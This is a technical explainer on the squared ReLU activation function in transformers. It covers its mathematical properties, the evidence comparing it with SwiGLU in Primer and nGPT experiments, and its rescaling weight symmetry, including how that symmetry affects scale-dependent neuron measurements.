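# Squared ReLU activations and their degree-two rescaling symmetry

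## What is squared ReLU, and what does a neuron compute with it?

Squared ReLU, also written ReLU², is the neural network activation function σ(z) = max(0, z)², which returns z² if the number z is positive and 0 otherwise. It is named after the older rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), whose output it squares. Without an activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, so the network could only compute a linear map.

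*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) brought squared ReLU into the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Squaring the ReLU was the most effective change found in an automated search over variations of the transformer's program. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) had already studied powers of ReLU, called "rectified polynomials", and found that the squared version classified handwritten digits slightly better than ReLU did.

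### A feed-forward layer as a sum of neurons

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, where squared ReLU sits, process each token's vector separately. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes the original ReLU version as

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

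The first matrix W₁ expands the vector x, typically to four times its length. The activation function then acts on each coordinate separately, and the second matrix W₂ brings the result back to the original length. Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026) trained two squared-ReLU models in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*. In the smaller one, the vector goes from 2,048 coordinates to 8,192 and back.

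Each of those 8,192 intermediate coordinates is a neuron. Neuron i has input weights wᵢ (a column of W₁), an optional bias bᵢ and output weights uᵢ (a row of W₂). Leaving aside the constant b₂, a squared-ReLU layer is then a sum over neurons:

f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)².

The pre-activation z = w·x + b is the number a neuron computes before applying the activation function. The activation σ(z) is that function's output. The contribution u σ(z) is the vector the neuron adds to the layer's output. Many transformers have no biases, and Shazeer's experiments also left them out.

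Suppose a neuron with w = (3, 4), no bias and a single output weight u = 2 receives the input x = (1, 0.5). The pre-activation is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5, the activation is 5² = 25 and the contribution is 2 × 25 = 50. Doubling the input to (2, 1) doubles the pre-activation to 10 and quadruples the contribution to 200.

With x = (1, −1), the pre-activation is 3 − 4 = −1. Since max(0, −1) = 0, the activation and the contribution are both zero. The input (100, −100) has a pre-activation of −100 and also gives zero. The line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0 separates the inputs that activate this neuron from those that don't, and a bias shifts that line. With b = −6, the first input's pre-activation falls from 5 to −1, so its contribution becomes zero. Activations are never negative, so u determines the sign of any nonzero contribution. If the output weights were the vector (2, −1), the first input's contribution would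 be (50, −25).

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the same sum in different terms, calling w a "key" and u a "value". The activation measures how well the input matches the key, and the layer outputs the sum of the values weighted by these activations. Researchers who try to explain what networks compute often start from this description, because it suggests examining neurons one at a time. They hope to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the sentiment of a passage or the first letter of a word. Both examples are among the test cases in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025).

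### Value, slope and curvature

Useful comparisons for squared ReLU are ReLU, the plain square z², and the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU). *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is roughly ReLU with a smoothed corner. It approaches ReLU far from zero in both directions but dips slightly below zero for negative z. In the table, φ is the standard normal density.

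| Function | z = −1 | z = 0.1 | z = 1 | z = 5 | Slope | Curvature (second derivative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 | 0 except at z = 0, where it is undefined |
| GELU | −0.159 | 0.054 | 0.841 | 5.000 | Φ(z) + zφ(z) | φ(z)(2 − z²) |
| Squared ReLU | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 25 | 2 max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0, 2 for z > 0 |
| z² | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 25 | 2z | 2 |

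Squared ReLU is zero on exactly the same inputs as ReLU. For positive pre-activations, squaring shrinks values below 1, enlarges values above 1, and increases the ratio between larger and smaller values. Two neurons with pre-activations of 0.1 and 5 have outputs that differ by a factor of 50 under ReLU and 2,500 under squared ReLU.

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin. The slope of squared ReLU is 2 max(0, z), which is continuous there, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2. *ReLU$^k$ Neural de Rham Complexes* (Hu, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses the general rule that the derivative of max(0, z)ᵏ is k max(0, z)ᵏ⁻¹. The slope of squared ReLU is therefore twice a ReLU, and its second derivative is twice a step function.

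*iFairy* (2025), which describes a language model whose weights take only the values ±1 and ±i, says it uses squared ReLU because the function keeps the zeros of ReLU and has a continuous derivative. It adds that the continuity makes training more stable. That does not follow from continuity alone, because the slope of squared ReLU also grows without limit, and a steep slope can destabilise training.

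Training adjusts weights using gradients, and the gradient has to pass through the activation function to reach the input weights, so the function's slope affects how much those weights change. In the backward pass that Madhyastha and colleagues write out, the gradient at a neuron's activation is multiplied by 2 max(0, z) to get the gradient at its pre-activation, z. This factor is 10 at z = 5 and 0.2 at z = 0.1, while ReLU's is 1 at both. The two slopes are equal at z = ½, so a squared-ReLU neuron receives a weaker signal than a ReLU neuron from inputs that barely activate it, and a stronger one from inputs that activate it strongly. In the worked example, the contribution changes at a rate of 20 per unit of the first input weight and 10 per unit of the second, compared with 2 and 1 for ReLU.

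For negative z, the slope is zero. If a neuron's pre-activation is negative on every training input, no gradient reaches its input weights, and Huang and Schlag (2024), in *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*, warn that such neurons can become permanently inactive. ReLU has the same weakness. For positive z, the slope of squared ReLU grows with z, whereas the slope of GELU never exceeds about 1.13. Huang and Schlag propose that this growing slope makes squared ReLU effective because it lets a network learn more from large activations. This is a hypothesis about training that cannot be settled from the formula alone.

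GELU also differs from squared ReLU in its second derivative. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives GELU's second derivative, which is zero at z = ±√2 and quickly approaches zero as |z| grows. Hendrycks and Gimpel's description of GELU as curved at all points is therefore not quite right. The second derivative of squared ReLU is 2 for all positive z.

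The plain square has the same value, slope and curvature as squared ReLU for positive z, and only the negative half differs. A plain square cannot distinguish 5 from −5. Hu and colleagues record the identity that links the two functions, which for the second power reads

σ(z) + σ(−z) = z².

For any z, ReLU(z)² + ReLU(−z)² = z², because one term is zero and the other is z². So two squared-ReLU neurons with opposite input weights (and opposite biases, if there are any) and the same output weights together compute a square. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, four squared-ReLU neurons can multiply two numbers exactly. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. *In-Context Estimation and Prediction for Parametric ODEs* (2026) uses squared ReLU in its theoretical constructions for this convenience. A layer of ordinary ReLU neurons can only approximate a product, because it is piecewise linear.

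### Why quadratic growth stays within limits

For large z, squared ReLU grows quadratically while ReLU and GELU grow only linearly, which So and colleagues single out as its most striking difference from the usual choices. Quadratic growth could be a hazard in a deep network, where one layer's output feeds the next. Most transformers limit this risk by normalising the vector x, that is, rescaling it to a fixed size, just before the feed-forward layer.

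The limit this sets follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which w·x can never exceed ‖w‖‖x‖, the product of the two vectors' lengths. Root-mean-square normalisation, a common variant, divides x by the root mean square of its d coordinates, which makes its length √d. (A learned gain usually follows for each coordinate, but one can absorb it into w.) Without a bias, then,

z ≤ ‖w‖√d and σ(z) ≤ ‖w‖²d.

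The example neuron has ‖w‖ = 5 and d = 2, so for normalised inputs its pre-activation is at most about 7.07 and its activation is at most 50. The input (1, 0.5), once normalised, gives an activation of 40.

This ceiling holds only for fixed weights. Training can lengthen w, and doubling its length quadruples the ceiling. Also, not every architecture has this safeguard before the feed-forward layer. Primer itself normalises after the layer instead.

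### Gated linear units with tied weights

Many language models use a different kind of feed-forward layer, the gated linear unit or GLU. It multiplies two linear projections of the input, one of which first passes through an activation function. Shazeer tested several versions, which differ in that function. ReGLU uses ReLU, and SwiGLU uses Swish, a smooth function close to GELU. A ReGLU neuron has two input vectors, w and v, and without biases its activation is

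max(0, w·x)(v·x).

ReGLU becomes squared ReLU when its two input matrices are the same, as So and colleagues point out. In that case v = w for every neuron, so with z = w·x each neuron computes max(0, z) × z. This product is z² if z is positive and zero otherwise, which is the same as max(0, z)².

From this identity and their own experiments, So and colleagues concluded that squared ReLU captures the benefits of gated layers in a simpler form. The identity alone shows only that squared ReLU is a special case of ReGLU. An untied ReGLU neuron can, for example, produce a negative activation, which a squared-ReLU neuron cannot. With w = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the input (−1, 2) gives 5 × (−1) = −5.

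Tying the gate and value weights removes one weight matrix. A gated layer has three matrices and an ordinary layer has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons in the gated layers by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter counts equal. A squared-ReLU layer therefore has 50% more neurons than a ReGLU layer with the same number of parameters, each more restricted. If the squared-ReLU layer performs better, the cause must be the extra neurons or the way the layer trains, because each neuron can compute only what a ReGLU neuron already could. Theory is little help in deciding between them. Shazeer credited the success of gated layers to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation.

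### Positive homogeneity

A function σ is positively homogeneous of degree k if

σ(az) = aᵏσ(z) for every z and every positive number a.

*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) gives ReLU as the standard example with k = 1, which means that max(0, az) = a max(0, z) for any positive a. This holds because multiplying z by a positive number never changes its sign. If z is zero or negative, both sides are zero, and if z is positive, both sides equal az. Squaring both sides gives max(0, az)² = a² max(0, z)², so squared ReLU is homogeneous of degree 2. For example, with a = 3 and z = 5, the left side is 15² = 225 and the right side is 9 × 25 = 225.

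The restriction to positive a is necessary. With a = −1 and z = 5, the left side of the equation is σ(−5) = 0, but the right side is 25. The plain square satisfies the equation for negative a as well, since (az)² = a²z² for every a.

GELU has no degree, because doubling a positive z doesn't always multiply the output by the same factor. Doubling z from 1 to 2 multiplies GELU by about 2.32, while doubling it from 2 to 4 multiplies GELU by about 2.05. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves more generally that no rescaling of GELU's input, except multiplying by 1, is equivalent to rescaling its output.

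Homogeneity explains why doubling the input in the worked example quadrupled the contribution. A transformer that normalises x first fixes the size of the input, so homogeneity matters mainly for the weights. Tripling w and b triples the pre-activation and multiplies the activation by nine, which dividing the output weights by nine cancels. Together, these changes are an example of a weight symmetry, which is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same on every input. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue many such symmetries in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. The most familiar is reordering the neurons, which works with any activation function because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

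## Which language models use squared ReLU, and does it beat the alternatives?

Squared ReLU entered language models through an automated search, before anyone had a theoretical reason to expect it to work well there. For this search, So and colleagues wrote the transformer as a program of basic TensorFlow operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication, maximum and squaring. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to edit the program. ReLU is a maximum with the constant 0, so adding one squaring instruction turns it into squared ReLU.

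The algorithm kept a population of 100 programs. At each step it chose a parent, made a random change such as deleting an instruction or altering a constant, and trained the result as a small language model. The population began as copies of the transformer, because 78% of random programs of the same length broke down numerically within five minutes of training.

Each program's score was its perplexity on a standard text dataset after a fixed amount of computing time. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model that guessed evenly among 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20. The nominal budget was 24 hours on a TPUv2, one of Google's machine-learning chips. During the search, So and colleagues cut this to 7 hours and stopped the worse half of the remaining programs at each of four checkpoints, so the average program trained for about 1.1 hours.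 They tried about 25,000 programs, then retrained the best 100 to pick the winner, Primer.

Because the budget fixed computing time and not the number of training steps, a change that slowed each step had to reduce the number of steps enough to compensate, as squaring did. The other change that helped consistently was a short convolution in the attention layers. It mixes each token's vectors, which attention uses to compare tokens, with the vectors of the two preceding tokens. So and colleagues call a transformer with only these two changes Primer-EZ.

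### How much of Primer's gain comes from squaring

Primer's best-known result is a 4.2-fold saving in compute. At 537 million parameters, it matched the final perplexity of T5, an earlier Google architecture, in 3,800 hours of chip time instead of 15,700. Much of that saving reflects T5's weakness as a baseline. A stronger baseline in the same study, Transformer++, which has SwiGLU layers and root-mean-square normalisation, reached the same perplexity in 4,600 hours. Primer's advantage over Transformer++ was therefore only about 1.2-fold, although it grew to 2-fold at the lower perplexity that Transformer++ eventually reached.

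At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer used a third of the compute that a GELU transformer needed to reach the same perplexity. With equal compute, it did better on 15 of 27 tasks with a single worked example and worse on 2. Primer also includes convolutions and several smaller changes, so these results don't measure the effect of squared ReLU alone.

The results on the search task better separate the effects of the two main changes. So and colleagues trained models of about 35 million parameters with the convolutions alone and with both changes. The last column of the table gives the compute each model needed to match the fully trained ReLU transformer.

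| Model | Final perplexity | Compute needed to match the ReLU transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ReLU | 35.44 | 100% |
| Transformer with GELU | 35.00 | 81% |
| Transformer++ (SwiGLU) | 34.87 | 73% |
| ReLU and convolutions | 34.26 | 57% |
| Squared ReLU and convolutions (Primer-EZ) | 33.53 | 43% |

Adding squared ReLU to the model with convolutions lowered its perplexity by 0.73 and cut the compute needed by about a quarter, without changing its speed. The model with convolutions alone already matched or beat Transformer++, so Primer-EZ's lead over Transformer++ doesn't show that squared ReLU is better than SwiGLU.

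Squaring had a larger effect in the Synthesizer, a transformer variant with a form of attention that takes less compute. When So and colleagues replaced ReLU with squared ReLU in a 145-million-parameter Synthesizer and changed nothing else, perplexity fell from 19.57 to 18.83, and the model needed about half the compute to match the original. It completed 996,000 steps in the time the original took for a million, so squaring added almost no time per step. Both experiments used ReLU as the baseline, and together they are good evidence that squared ReLU improves on it in models that predict the next token.

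To compare squared ReLU with gated layers, So and colleagues trained transformers with different activation functions on C4, a large collection of web text, for 525,000 steps each. They report that squared ReLU gave better quality than ReGLU and SwiGLU. This is Primer's most direct evidence for preferring squared ReLU to a gated layer.

The advantage did not extend to masked language modelling, in which a model fills in missing stretches of text. So and colleagues tested this with an encoder–decoder model, in which one transformer reads the damaged text and a second writes the missing parts. They applied the Primer-EZ changes to the second transformer and left the first as a Transformer++. The log perplexity was 1.787, compared with 1.792 when both were Transformer++ and 1.838 for the ordinary transformer. On later tasks, the model scored higher on a language-understanding benchmark but lower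 on a question-answering benchmark. So and colleagues concluded that Primer only matched Transformer++ in this setting. They trained each of their own models once, so even the direction of the small difference is uncertain.

### Models that use squared ReLU

The largest models that use squared ReLU come from NVIDIA. An earlier Nemotron model with about 340 billion parameters expands each vector from 18,432 to 73,728 coordinates and applies squared ReLU to each coordinate.

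The newer Nemotron 3 family replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size state. Its feed-forward layers are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) specifies squared ReLU for these layers and no biases in the linear layers. Nano has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active per token.

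*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scales this architecture to 120 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends Super's architecture to 550 billion. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) describes squared ReLU as part of the Nemotron 3 architecture, so the two larger models very probably use it. *Nemotron 3 Super* also refers to two weight matrices per expert, which is consistent with an ungated layer. NVIDIA calls Ultra, released in June 2026, the final model of the family.

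If Ultra keeps the activation function, it has far more squared-ReLU neurons than the older model. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 512 experts with 5,120 neurons each, and the router picks 22 experts for each token. A shared expert with 10,240 neurons also processes every token, so each token uses about 123,000 of the layer's 2.6 million neurons.

Several research models use squared ReLU in the hope of saving computation. Madhyastha and colleagues used the ungated form in their two models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used a gated form in *Q-Sparse*, a method that keeps only the largest entries of the vector entering each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. They added squared ReLU to produce more zeros. They trained models of 300 million to 7 billion parameters, some with ordinary weights and some with BitNet b1.58 weights, which take only three values.

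In the notation used for ReGLU, a neuron in Q-Sparse computes

max(0, w·x)²(v·x).

*Q-Sparse* multiplies squared ReLU by a second projection of the input. With squared-ReLU weights w = (3, 4), second-projection weights v = (1, 0) and input x = (1, 0.5), the activation is 25 × 1 = 25. Doubling x gives 100 × 2 = 200, an eightfold increase, compared with fourfold for plain squared ReLU. This different scaling also changes the weight symmetries. As in ReGLU, the activation can also be negative. A good result for *Q-Sparse* is therefore only weak evidence about plain squared ReLU.

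### SwiGLU against squared ReLU in a normalised transformer

The most thorough recent comparison favours SwiGLU. Loshchilov and Ginsburg of NVIDIA published it in August 2026 as part of their work on nGPT, a transformer that keeps its weight vectors at length 1 throughout training. They trained models of six sizes based on the Nemotron 3 architecture, once with squared ReLU and once with SwiGLU. The two versions had the same number of parameters, arithmetic operations and training tokens, so the SwiGLU layers had fewer neurons.

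SwiGLU had a lower loss than squared ReLU at every size, on both the training data and the validation data (text held back from training). The table gives the difference as a percentage of the squared-ReLU loss.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | SwiGLU's advantage, training loss | SwiGLU's advantage, validation loss | Extra compute for squared ReLU to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
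| 1B | 0.21B | 88B | 0.42% | 0.38% | 7% |
| 2B | 0.37B | 140B | 0.63% | 0.64% | 13% |
| 4B | 0.61B | 215B | 0.50% | 0.49% | 10% |
| 7B | 0.91B | 310B | 0.69% | 0.65% | 13% |
| 14B | 1.74B | 560B | 0.92% | 0.94% | 19% |
| 30B | 3.23B | 1,000B | 0.99% | 0.82% | 16% |

The last column converts the validation losses into compute. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that loss is proportional to C^(−0.054), where C is the training compute. By this estimate, a model whose loss is 1% higher than another's needs about 20% more compute to match it.

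Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate from the largest model's training loss that a 1% difference could speed up training by about 20–25%. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower in their experiments, which leaves a net advantage of 15–20%. They say the gap widens with compute, and recommend SwiGLU as the default for nGPT.

The estimate from validation losses is somewhat smaller. For the largest model, squared ReLU would need about 16% more compute to match SwiGLU, or about 11% after allowing for SwiGLU's slower speed. The validation gap narrowed between the 14B and 30B models, although the overall trend is upward. The dataset had only about 500 billion distinct tokens, so the 30B model saw most of them at least twice. Validation loss is the safer guide because a lower training loss on repeated text can partly reflect memorisation.

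Each comparison appears to be a single run, but SwiGLU did better in all six, so chance is unlikely to explain the direction of the result. Unequal tuning is also unlikely to explain it. The paper reports no separate tuning for SwiGLU, and its main experiments use squared ReLU, so any bias from the settings probably favoured squared ReLU.

A more serious limitation is that every model in the comparison was normalised. In nGPT, a neuron's input weights w and output weights u both have length 1, and so does the vector that the model passes between layers. A pre-activation is therefore the cosine of the angle between w and the input, multiplied by learned scale factors. Doubling a neuron's scale factor still quadruples its activation, because squared ReLU is homogeneous of degree two. But the model also normalises the output of the whole feed-forward block, so doubling every neuron's scale factor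 would have no effect.

In an ordinary transformer, training can make w longer, which increases both the neuron's activation and the gradient that reaches w. Huang and Schlag's proposed explanation for the success of squared ReLU depends on large activations producing large gradients. nGPT fixes the lengths of w and u, so only the scale factors can produce this growth. Its training also differs in other ways, including a modified optimiser and no weight decay, which usually shrinks weights slightly at every step. SwiGLU's advantage might therefore be larger, smaller or absent in an unnormalised model. Khona and colleagues supplied results for unnormalised models in the main experiment, but those models all used squared ReLU.

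In that main experiment, the nGPT recipe lowered the 30B model's validation loss by 2.97% compared with ordinary training. Switching from squared ReLU to SwiGLU lowered it by a further 0.82%.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Loshchilov and Ginsburg found SwiGLU better than squared ReLU in nGPT, whereas So and colleagues found the reverse in their Primer experiments. Model size can't explain why the winner changed, because SwiGLU was already ahead in the smallest nGPT model. That model uses 0.21 billion parameters per token, which is within the range of Primer's experiments, where the largest model had 1.9 billion parameters. Size may still affect how much SwiGLU wins by, since its lead in nGPT tends to grow with model size.

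The answer may depend partly on how each experiment matches gated and ungated layers. A gated layer has a third weight matrix, which gives it extra capacity unless the layer has fewer neurons, as in Shazeer's experiments. Loshchilov and Ginsburg matched parameter counts, so extra capacity can't explain why SwiGLU did better in their experiments.

The optimiser and its settings are another difference. So and colleagues used Adafactor with published settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the original transformer, without adjusting them for Primer. They present this as a strength, because others can adopt the changes without extra work. This approach is less suitable for ranking activation functions, because the slope of squared ReLU grows with the pre-activation, and the learning rate that suits it best may not be the one that suits SwiGLU. If both use the same learning rate, the result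 depends partly on which function that rate suits better.

Normalisation may also matter, because it limits how large squared-ReLU activations can get. Primer lacks the usual normalisation just before the feed-forward layer, whereas nGPT constrains the weights as well as the activations.

When the gap is small, the ranking can also depend on whether loss or speed is measured. A gated layer does about as much arithmetic as an ungated layer with the same number of parameters, but it may take longer to run. In So and colleagues' experiments, Transformer++ ran about 5% slower than the ordinary transformer on one type of chip, and about 1% faster on another with different software. A 5% slowdown would cancel most of SwiGLU's benefit in the smallest nGPT model, where its lower loss is worth about 7% in compute, but SwiGLU would still be clearly ahead in the 14B model, where its lower loss is worth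 about 19%.

A natural way to settle the question would be to replace squared ReLU with SwiGLU in that experiment's unnormalised baseline, keeping the number of parameters equal. Researchers would need to tune the learning rate separately for each version and report both the loss and the training time.

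## How can a neuron's weights be rescaled without changing the output?

Multiplying a squared-ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number a, and dividing its output weights by a², leaves the layer's output the same on every input. This is the rescaling symmetry:

w → aw, b → ab, u → u/a².

It follows directly from homogeneity. The new pre-activation is aw·x + ab = a(w·x + b) = az. Because squared ReLU is homogeneous of degree 2, the new activation is σ(az) = a²σ(z). The new output weights cancel the factor a²:

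(u/a²) × a²σ(z) = uσ(z).

The neuron's contribution is therefore the same as before. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so it doesn't change either.

*Noether* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) proves this for activation functions of degree 1, such as ReLU, and extends it to any degree p, where the output weights must be divided by aᵖ. Its examples include rectified powers such as squared ReLU. The proof uses only the activation function of the layer being rescaled, so the other layers can be of any kind. The symmetry therefore holds in a transformer, where attention layers sit between the feed-forward layers.

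On the input (1, 0.5), a neuron with w = (3, 4), no bias and u = 2 has a pre-activation of 5, an activation of 25 and a contribution of 50. Scaling the input weights by a = 2 gives (6, 8), which raises the pre-activation to 10 and the activation to 100. Dividing u by 4 gives 0.5, so the contribution is still 0.5 × 100 = 50. Dividing u by 2, which would be correct for ReLU, gives u = 1 and a contribution of 100, twice the original. A 1% increase in w requires a decrease of about 2% in u.

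The bias has to be scaled by the same factor as the input weights. With b = −3, the same neuron has a pre-activation of 2, an activation of 4 and a contribution of 8. Doubling w and b gives a pre-activation of 4 and an activation of 16, so reducing the output weight from 2 to 0.5 keeps the contribution at 8. If b stayed at −3, the pre-activation would be 7 and the contribution would be 24.5.

The factor a must be positive. Zero would erase the input weights, and a negative factor would make the neuron respond to the opposite inputs. For example, with a = −1, u stays at 2 because a² is 1, but w becomes (−3, −4). The contribution on (1, 0.5) drops from 50 to 0, and the contribution on (−1, −0.5) rises from 0 to 50. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* lists the same restriction for ReLU.

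### One free scale for each neuron

Every neuron can have its own factor a. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* used layers of 3,072 neurons, and a transformer with 12 such layers has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 factors that can be chosen independently. If the vectors entering the layers have 768 coordinates, each neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, or 1,536 dimensions in total. The symmetry makes one of them redundant.

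*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "scale orbit" for all the weight settings reachable from a given starting point by such rescalings. In the example, with the direction of w fixed, the orbit is the curve u = 50/‖w‖², which passes through ‖w‖ = 1 with u = 50, ‖w‖ = 5 with u = 2, and ‖w‖ = 10 with u = 0.5. The network computes the same function at every point on this curve, so its prediction loss is also the same.

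*Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) describes such curves as flat directions and warns that a ReLU network's weights can drift along them until adjacent layers have very different scales, without changing the function. Along these curves, multiplying w by 10 changes the ratio ‖w‖/‖u‖ by a factor of 1,000 for squared ReLU, compared with 100 for ReLU. Training may still favour some points on the curve, for example because weight decay penalises large weights.

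*Path-conditioned training* (2026) writes each ReLU rescaling as a diagonal matrix acting on the list of the network's parameters. The matrix multiplies one neuron's input weights and bias by λ, divides its output weights by λ, and leaves the other parameters unchanged. For squared ReLU, the matrix is the same except that the entries for the output weights are 1/λ² instead of 1/λ. Diagonal matrices commute, so the order in which we rescale the neurons doesn't matter.

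When one layer of neurons feeds directly into the next, a weight between two neurons is an output weight of the first and an input weight of the second. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the combined rule for ReLU, which multiplies that weight by the second neuron's factor and divides it by the first's. With squared ReLU, the weight is divided by the square of the first neuron's factor instead. If the first neuron's factor is 2 and the second's is 3, the weight is multiplied by 3/2 with ReLU and by 3/4 with squared ReLU. A transformer has no such weights between its feed-forward layers, because each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of passing it directly to other neurons.

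Reordering the neurons also leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 3,072 neurons has about 10⁹³⁸¹ possible orders. These reorderings are discrete, so they don't add to the 36,864 continuous directions.

Reorderings and positive rescalings together form the layer's built-in symmetry group. For the matrices in the feed-forward formula, let D be a diagonal matrix containing the neurons' factors and P a permutation matrix. The general change is

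W₁ → W₁DP, b₁ → b₁DP, W₂ → P⁻¹D⁻²W₂,

with b₂ left alone. The exponent −2 is the only difference from ReLU, for which it would be −1. Rotations that mix the activations of different neurons are not part of this group.

### Measurements that depend on the scale

Two networks related by rescaling compute the same function and differ only in how their weights represent it. A measurement that changes under rescaling therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale as well as on the neuron's effect on the output.

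The arbitrary scale disappears if we divide w by its length and move that length into the output weights. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, do this for activation functions of any positive degree. For squared ReLU without biases, their description of a neuron uses the direction φ = w/‖w‖ and the vector r = ‖w‖²u, and the contribution is

r σ(φ·x).

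In the example, φ = (0.6, 0.8) and r = 25 × 2 = 50. On the input (1, 0.5), φ·x is 1, so the neuron contributes 50. The rescaled neuron with w = (6, 8) and u = 0.5 has the same φ and r.

The length of r is the norm product, ‖w‖²‖u‖. In a layer without biases, this is also the size of the neuron's largest possible contribution on an input of length 1, which occurs when x points in the direction of w. With a bias, the largest contribution also depends on b/‖w‖. Rescaling preserves both the norm product and b/‖w‖.

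The table shows how several measurements change when a = 2. The input is (1, 0.5) unless the row says otherwise.

| Measurement | Before | After | Unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of w | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | Yes |
| Direction of u (here, its sign) | Positive | Positive | Yes |
| Norm product ‖w‖²‖u‖ | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Contribution | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Inputs that activate the neuron | 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 0 | 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 0 | Yes |
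| Activations on (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) | 25 and 100 | 100 and 400 | Only their order and ratio |
| ‖w‖ | 5 | 10 | No |
| ‖u‖ | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| ‖w‖‖u‖ | 10 | 5 | No |
| Whether the activation exceeds 50 | No | Yes | No |

The ReLU symmetry multiplies one length by a and divides the other by a, so the product ‖w‖‖u‖ stays the same. With squared ReLU, the product changes by a factor of 1/a. Code that uses this product to compare neurons in ReLU networks can therefore give arbitrary results when applied to squared ReLU.

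Rescaling multiplies all of a neuron's activations by the same positive number, which preserves their order across inputs. The list of texts that most strongly activate a neuron is therefore the same for every equivalent setting of the weights. But each neuron can have its own factor, so the list of the most active neurons on a given text can change completely.

Fixed thresholds have the same problem. If a researcher treats activations below 1 as negligible, setting a = 0.1 makes the example neuron count as negligible because its activation falls from 25 to 0.25. Yet u rises to 200, so the neuron still contributes 50. On a given set of inputs, shrinking every neuron's input weights far enough brings all activations below 1, while enlarging them far enough leaves only exact zeros below 1. The measured activation sparsity of the same function can therefore range from the true share of zeros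 to 100%.

Three kinds of threshold are unaffected by rescaling. Counting exact zeros works because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change which activations are zero. A threshold set as a fraction of each neuron's own maximum activation works because rescaling multiplies the activation and the maximum by the same factor. A researcher can also apply the threshold to the size of the neuron's contribution, ‖u‖σ(z), instead of the activation.

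On a computer, the symmetry can be slightly inexact. Multiplying by a power of two usually changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so the rescaled neuron gives the same result unless a number becomes too large or too small to store. Rescaling by other factors introduces rounding errors.

### How rescaling can reverse a ranking

Researchers sometimes rank neurons by the size of their weights, for example to decide which ones to remove. The table compares the example neuron, A, and two rescaled versions of it with a second neuron, B, which has w = (4, 0) and u = 2.

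| Neuron | ‖w‖ | ‖u‖ | ‖w‖‖u‖ | ‖w‖²‖u‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| A with a = 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| A with a = ½ | 2.5 | 8 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

Before rescaling, A and B tie on ‖u‖, and A ranks above B on the other three measures. Rescaling A with a = ½ puts it below B on ‖w‖, and rescaling it with a = 2 puts it below B on ‖w‖‖u‖. A rule that removes the neuron with the smallest ‖w‖‖u‖ would therefore remove B from the original network but A from the one rescaled with a = 2. The two networks, which computed the same function before the removal, would then compute different functions.

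The norm product always ranks A first, so it is consistent, but it isn't necessarily a good measure of importance. On the input (1, −0.5), for example, A has a pre-activation of 1 and contributes 2, while B has a pre-activation of 4 and contributes 32. A neuron with a large norm product can also contribute little in practice if few inputs activate it. The average size of a neuron's contribution on real text accounts for this, and rescaling doesn't change that average.

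### Normalisation gains and the residual stream

When learned gains follow the normalisation before a feed-forward layer, a neuron's pre-activation without a bias is

z = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼnⱼ,

where n is the normalised vector and g contains the gains. The neuron's effective input weights are the products wⱼgⱼ, and these are the weights to use when calculating the norm product.

Leaving out the gains can change a ranking. If g = (2, 1), neuron A's effective weights are (6, 4), so its norm product is 52 × 2 = 104. B's are (8, 0), so its norm product is 64 × 2 = 128. B now ranks above A, although A was ahead before we included the gains.

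Gains add another symmetry. If we double the gain of one coordinate and halve the corresponding input weight of every neuron in the layer, the effective weights stay the same, although the directions of the stored vectors w change. The direction of w in the earlier table is therefore meaningful only after we multiply in the gains.

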